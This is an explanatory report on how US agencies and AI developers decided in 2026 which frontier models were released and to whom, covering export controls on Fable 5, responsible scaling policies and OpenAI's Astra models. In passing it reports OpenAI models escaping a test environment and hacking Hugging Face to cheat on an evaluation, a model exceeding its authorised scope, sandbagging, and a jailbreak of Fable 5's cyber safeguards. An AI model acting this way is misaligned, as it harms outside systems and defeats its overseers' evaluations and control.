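# AI Safety and National Security: Who Decides Which Frontier Models Are Released, and to Whom

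## What determines who can use a frontier model, and which government bodies are involved?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. The main American developers include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Microsoft; and Elon Musk's xAI. Until 2026, these companies decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could use it. That year the US government became involved in these decisions in several ways, and in June it forced a model off the market three days after launch.

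Anyone who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls lets customers send requests over the internet, and it can refuse a request, close an account or shut down the service. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. If it doesn't publish them, access depends on the developer's own rules and, since 2026, on what officials can order or persuade the developer to do.

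### From internal use to open weights

Some models never leave the company. Staff use them for research, and government testers may see them too. In May 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The company can easily withdraw an internal model by switching it off, but that doesn't make the model harmless. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

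A developer can also give access only to a short list of trusted partners. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic could end anyone's access. The company also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first such account Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

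The developer may not be the only one who decides which partners get access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 26 June 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A restricted release can also accept applications instead of relying on invitations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a later model in the same line, describes verification programmes to which security teams and life scientists can apply.

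Public access with safeguards is the form most people know. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop misuse. They include refusals trained into the model, monitoring, account checks, and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that scan requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of partners as Mythos 5, with fewer. When a Fable 5 user raised a risky subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions.

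Public access of this kind can be revoked at any scale. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company began cutting off every customer the same day, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Service came back on 1 July, as Bove (2026) independently confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But nobody can recall code that the model has already written or a flaw that it has already pointed out to someone.

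Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw access. Anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on private machines, and those copies keep working even if the developer publishes a better version or changes the licence. The classifiers, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a competent user can remove them with further training. An order like the one in June could not shut off these copies, so any government check on an open-weight model has to come before publication.

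### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a software error that an intruder can use to get in. Security engineers have to find vulnerabilities before they can repair them, and they often write a working exploit (code that uses the flaw) to prove that one is real. Attackers also find flaws and write exploits, so people call the skill dual-use, a term from export law for goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models with sensors, lasers and avionics because they are all dual-use. The comparison is loose, because a model's host can monitor every request and stop answering, while a laser's maker can't monitor its use after the sale.

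Developers cannot easily leave security skills out of a model that codes well. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general coding ability, because a model that is good at understanding and modifying complex software will also be good at finding flaws in it. The company claims that Mythos Preview identified thousands of "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers and therefore not yet fixed. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had anything comparable, but whether this works depends on how fast the patches go out.

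Biological capabilities, like cyber capabilities, can be used to help or to harm, and Anthropic restricts its most capable models in both areas. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. Yet Executive Order 14409, which set up the US pre-release review on 2 June, covers only cyber capability. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives no reason for leaving biology out. The reason is probably that security agencies are responsible for running and defending computer networks, so a model that can break software threatens their own systems and is also a tool they want. Mythos Preview had drawn their attention to this in April by finding flaws in real systems. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes the disarray in the administration's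 hands-off AI policy to models of this kind.

The agencies grew more worried over the year. On 2 December, three US cyber agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

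### Accidents, criminals and rival states

"Security" in these debates covers at least three different worries, and a measure that makes sense for one can be useless for another.

Accidents and, more seriously, loss of control can happen without a malicious user. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Stricter limits on which customers could use the models would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

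Safeguards and account checks apply directly to criminal misuse because it involves a customer or someone posing as one. Ordinary criminal law also applies, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The worry about giving a rival state an advantage is about who has the capability, whatever they do with it. The June order applied to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, regardless of purpose. Theft raises the same worry, because a state that stole a model's weights would escape every safeguard on the developer's servers. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of protection developed by the Rand Corporation, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic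 models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Officials also want their own side to have the best models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June (NSPM-11) directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models broadly available to their staff.

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order shows how these aims conflict, because it hinders criminals but also slows some of the defence against hostile states. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that had alarmed the government. It also says that harmless requests are flagged more often during routine coding and debugging. An engineer at a bank or hospital who is checking code for holes that a foreign intelligence service might use will therefore sometimes be refused and get a weaker model's answer. Anthropic gave no figure for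 how often harmless requests are flagged, so nobody can tell from the published data how much defensive work is slowed.

### The government bodies and their powers

No US agency licenses frontier models. Executive Order 14409 divides the work among many offices and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The powers that exist come mostly from older export and procurement law.

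- The Department of Commerce controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can require a licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. It can impose that on a single company at once, without a published rule, by what a law-firm briefing on Mondaq (2026) describes as an "is informed" letter.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It sits inside Commerce and can't block anything: neither the companies nor the rest of the government have any legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.
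- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, runs a classified test of models' cyber skills, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may decline to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the assessment, Breaking Defense (2026) noted.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, issues binding directives on cyber defence to civilian federal agencies. These do not bind AI developers.
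- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, works in the White House and has a consulting role under the order. His influence goes further than that: in June he was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it shares the task of designing the voluntary review.
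- The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, can exclude a supplier from its systems and its contractors' work as a "supply-chain risk". It did this to Anthropic in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. It has no direct regulatory powers either.

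Formal powers are a poor guide to who decided what. Commerce issued the June order, but Transformer describes White House staff, the Treasury Secretary and business leaders competing to influence the president, with CAISI in a minor role. The rules of the review are also hard for outsiders to judge, because the White House finalised them in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) set out the unanswered questions about them in *The Many Open Questions*.

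On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the head of US intelligence, chairs it, and its announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days. The Justice Department then set up its own task force against foreign and criminal interference with American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

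Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that staff had been asked to report there informally. Separately, iDNES.cz's Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) gives the deadlines that the companies accepted in December for their own promises.

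### Main events, February to December 2026

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models, though press accounts sometimes confuse them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in April. Its successor, Mythos 5, launched in June and shares its underlying model with Fable 5. The Mondaq briefing mistakenly calls the April model "Mythos 5". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the June launch correctly.

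| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Anthropic refuses to loosen limits on autonomous weapons; the Department of War designates it a supply-chain risk in March | Tom's Hardware |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for partners only | Quartz |
| April | The White House removes CAISI's new director after four days | Transformer |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI |
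| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 5 June | President Trump issues NSPM-11 on AI for national security | Congressional Research Service |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to both models; Anthropic suspends them for all users | Anthropic |
| By mid-June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Hindustan Times |
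| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The press reports the administration's request to OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6 | Stan |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Bove |
| August | The White House finalises the voluntary review framework, unpublished | CBS News |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
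| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| 12 October | The press reports a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House | Reuters |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its Super Intelligence Task Force | Engadget |
| 8 November | The press reports that CAISSI staff informally answer to a White House office | Associated Press |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office disclose AI discoveries affecting encryption | Matishak and Martin |
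| By 4 December | AI companies promise outside auditors by the end of the year and a first meeting of an oversight committee by 31 January 2027 | iDNES.cz |

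## How do developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model?

No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI says it chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that September. The large developers make these decisions under policies they wrote themselves. Each policy names the abilities the company considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and states what the company must do, and who must agree, once a model crosses a threshold. The company can also change its policy, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

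Developers' own policies now partly overlap with law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law for frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its internal policy.

### Thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind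 of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds and, for each, lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its current protections, such as classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It expects these to meet its recommended industry standard too. At a higher threshold, where models can automate AI research, it thinks developers probably need security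 around level 4 on Rand's five-level scale. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and complete logs of critical AI development, but does not commit to a security level.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice with basic training | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds |
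| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a human | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without a human | No threshold |
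| Automated AI research | High: worth a capable mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Under study, no threshold | Has enough access and autonomy for catastrophic sabotage to be plausible |

Anthropic and OpenAI set quite different thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years normally would. If developers usually triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, effective scale grows ninefold, so a doubled pace would mean 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth in a year. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can act as a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of model in a fifth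 of the time that took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. The measures aren't the same, but a fivefold speed-up is plainly a higher threshold than a twofold one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets them for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It tests models at intervals meant to give warning before one reaches a threshold. If a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a corporate governance body has to approve the safety case before release.

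These policies address national security mostly by specifying whom to keep out. Anthropic wants defences that hold against the strongest attackers not bound by a comparable safety regime, which for the most capable models include top-tier states. It also plans to send policymakers recommendations for spotting new biological threats early. For nuclear and radiological risks, unlike other risks, OpenAI would decide on further steps in consultation with the US government because so much of the relevant information is classified. The companies' own executives still decide whether to release a model.

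### Tests and signatures

Testers need to find the most a model can do, which ordinary use may not show. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out its abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by using test methods that overcome this or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

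Since 2024 Anthropic has required its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, rather than tying its thresholds to fixed tests. This lets staff use newer and better tests but leaves more to judgement. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for automated research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

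At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and is outside the normal shareholder structure.

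Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a new model does not automatically get one. But a public release that is significantly more capable than its predecessors requires a separate risk analysis. At least 200 employees see the full report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These employees may be the most useful check in this system, since they can compare what the company publishes with what it knows.

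Anthropic also assesses its own progress. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It based this on its own comparison of an automated system with the reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers.

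### If competitors don't hold back

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument works if the company is more careful than those who would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, so the argument gives each a reason to continue.

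Anthropic still has two firm commitments to delay, both of which apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are as good. Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown, which seems by far the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve.

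The commitments also depend on knowing what competitors have not yet released. A company can sometimes infer this from hiring or published research, but it can't inspect another company's unreleased models. US intelligence agencies might know more about a Chinese developer's models, but Anthropic's policy has no procedure for getting that information.

In April 2025, OpenAI similarly said that it might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Loosening safeguards is tempting because they use up resources. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules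 after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a rival without such monitoring can use for something else.

On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

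Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but the difference affects what Anthropic must do. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and it says no released model has. Its commitments about competitors start earlier, when such a model is imminent. Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold twice since February, and noted in July that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If the Financial Times' unverified December report is right, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet has the level of security that Anthropic recommends at this point.

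### Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but its policy has no threshold for hacking. The July version lists none, and the log of changes since April records no removal of one. Anthropic's executives therefore made its most consequential release decision to that point on their own judgement, and nothing in the policy's threshold table required it. They deserve credit for giving up sales that the policy allowed, but they could also have decided the other way without breaking the policy.

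Outside evidence supported the restriction. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no defenders trying to detect and remove intruders, so the result applies best to small, poorly guarded networks. The test did not measure how much harder it would be to attack a better-defended target, such as a well-run bank.

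Anthropic could have released the model to everyone with classifiers to block attacks, as it did with Fable 5 two months later. In April it evidently did not trust its safeguards enough to do that. Instead, it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic favoured launch partners whose software many others run. That choice is easy to defend, because a repair by Apple, Microsoft or the Linux Foundation reaches an enormous number of machines, whereas a hospital that finds a flaw in its operating system can only report it and wait. It worked less well for organisations that depend on those suppliers. A patch helps a hospital or a water utility only after somebody installs it, which can take months on old equipment, and a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Such organisations might have used the model to check their own systems and specialised software,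 which no launch partner was likely to examine for them.

All eleven named launch partners are based in the United States, and JPMorganChase is the only bank among them. Its competitors may be just as important to the financial system. The full group also included 40-odd other organisations, but membership still depended on an invitation from a private company, and an institution left out had no formal way to appeal.

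### OpenAI's Daybreak and the two Astra models

OpenAI's thresholds do cover hacking, and the highest is called Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could no longer rule out a Critical level in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September it confirmed the level, the first time it had done so for any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

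The 2025 framework promised that OpenAI would halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks, and began to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the urgency to Astra, rapid progress in its own research and the July break-in at Hugging Face. It is hard to say whether the partial pause satisfied the promise, because OpenAI did not confirm the Critical level until September, when it also set out stronger safeguards. But it plainly had to work out much of the standard when the model that needed it already existed.

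OpenAI started the rollout two days later. The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and according to the launch announcement, users can get wider access with looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI sold the model and held back one skill, much as Anthropic did in June when it split one model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas in April Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public. A company outside Daybreak can still use Astra for its other work, so exclusion is less of a disadvantage than it was under Glasswing. But safety now depends on refusals and classifiers that millions of people can try to get around, while outsiders could not try to jailbreak Mythos Preview because they had no access to it.

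OpenAI's next decision, by contrast, was to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This is a different fault from being good at hacking. A customer with no bad intentions could ask such a model for one thing and find that it had also done another, perhaps on a system it had no permission to touch.

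OpenAI has since presented the decision as part of a general practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before customers get it. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment.

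The case is good evidence that a developer can stop a launch it had planned and presumably wanted. It is weaker evidence of what developers do under normal conditions. OpenAI made the decision two months after its models had attacked another company, when a second public failure would have been very damaging, so caution also served its commercial interest. A harder test would be a model with a less visible fault and a competitor about to launch.

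### The case for and against leaving it to developers

Developers can act on a test result within hours. OpenAI issued a public warning a few days after getting new test results on Astra, while the White House took until August to settle the rules for a review the president had ordered on 2 June. Developers also have the model, its training history and the staff who built it, all of which an outside examiner has to ask for.

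The best independent evidence on developers' judgement comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic gave it a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the danger but may have been late to recognise that the models had crossed the threshold. The review covers only one developer and one kind of risk, and Anthropic shared the material voluntarily.

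METR's findings are hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is a limited improvement.

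Developers don't always know what their models are doing, either. OpenAI says its agents probably attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and that it discovered this only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so the same lapse is less likely now, but in July it was not safe to assume that developers know their models best.

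Commercial pressure is harder to measure, because a company rarely records that it accepted a risk for money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The vagueness of the policies matters more than that dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, objects that OpenAI lists sensible safeguards against misuse without making clear how much assurance would be enough. Managers under pressure to launch can meet such a vague requirement with a weak argument.

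Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial pressure to lower standards "very real" and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. He also believes that a leading company can raise standards across the industry, because recruits and customers reward responsible behaviour and rivals then copy it. The embedded evaluators are some evidence for this, because Anthropic committed to them on its own in September and OpenAI promised to match it. But companies would find it harder to copy a practice that delays a profitable product than one that attracts recruits.

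Developers cannot see classified information about threats, and better tests would not change that. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service already has access to a particular power company's systems, or that it has been collecting flaws in one brand of router. Either fact could change who should get a model first, and a developer choosing partners from public information would miss it. The agencies could brief a few cleared employees, which would help with individual decisions but would also give the agencies influence over who gets the model. The NSA has its own interest in those decisions because it exploits software flaws as well as fixing them.

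Of all the release decisions developers make, they have the weakest claim to choosing whom to protect first. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to judge whether Mythos Preview can break into a network, but that expertise doesn't help them decide whether a bank should get a head start over a hospital, or an American utility over a British one. In April somebody had to choose quickly, and no public body had a list ready, so Anthropic's choice was probably better than waiting for one. That justification was weaker by the time OpenAI opened Daybreak to more users.

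## What happened when the US government took Fable 5 off the market?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. It was the first time the company had lost control of a release decision. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts of how dangerous the bypass was, and neither has withdrawn its account.

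### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told officials about the launch of Fable 5 several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, as Dawn reported. Officials later complained that Anthropic had released it before the clearinghouse planned in Executive Order 14409 existed, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The order was a week old and its review was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule, though it could have waited.

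Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

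Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing the new model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including other developers' models.

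Bessent, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met on Friday 12 June to discuss the model. Accounts of the government's contact with Anthropic that day conflict. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

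Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction to warn him that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realised that the letter would force him to take the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

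The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg reported, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that it cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named the users officials feared but did not explain what was wrong with the model. Anthropic complained about that omission the same day.

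The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection may show where a customer is, but the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Because the company faced penalties for mistakes, it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. Within days, lawyers raised the separate question of whether export law applies to a model that people use over the internet.

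### Nineteen days of talks

By Sunday 14 June senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter that day asking the government to lift the controls, and the total later passed 100. Anthropic's staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Wednesday Amodei and President Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France without settling the matter.

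Fable 5 was still offline on the evening of 18 June, although some websites say it came back that day. Herrera and Nolan's article, published that evening, describes both models as offline. An Anthropic executive in Seoul had just told reporters that he expected them back "in the coming days".

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Bove counts over 100 companies and federal agencies in the annex, all based in the United States. Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the annex's list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

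So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Officials may have trusted a list of named users more than they trusted classifiers, which would explain the order even if the safeguards were the problem. Anthropic had relied on the same kind of list in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, but now Lutnick had final approval over who was on it.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A US official told Axios that several agency heads had to approve Anthropic's changes first. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no interagency review had preceded the order imposing the controls and that none was required.

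### How serious was the bypass?

The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly his chief adviser on AI. His 13 June post was not an official finding but an account of what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his argument that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it is hard to treat a bypass that lets people operate it as minor.

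On 12 June, Anthropic said that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. The first statement had not mentioned this.

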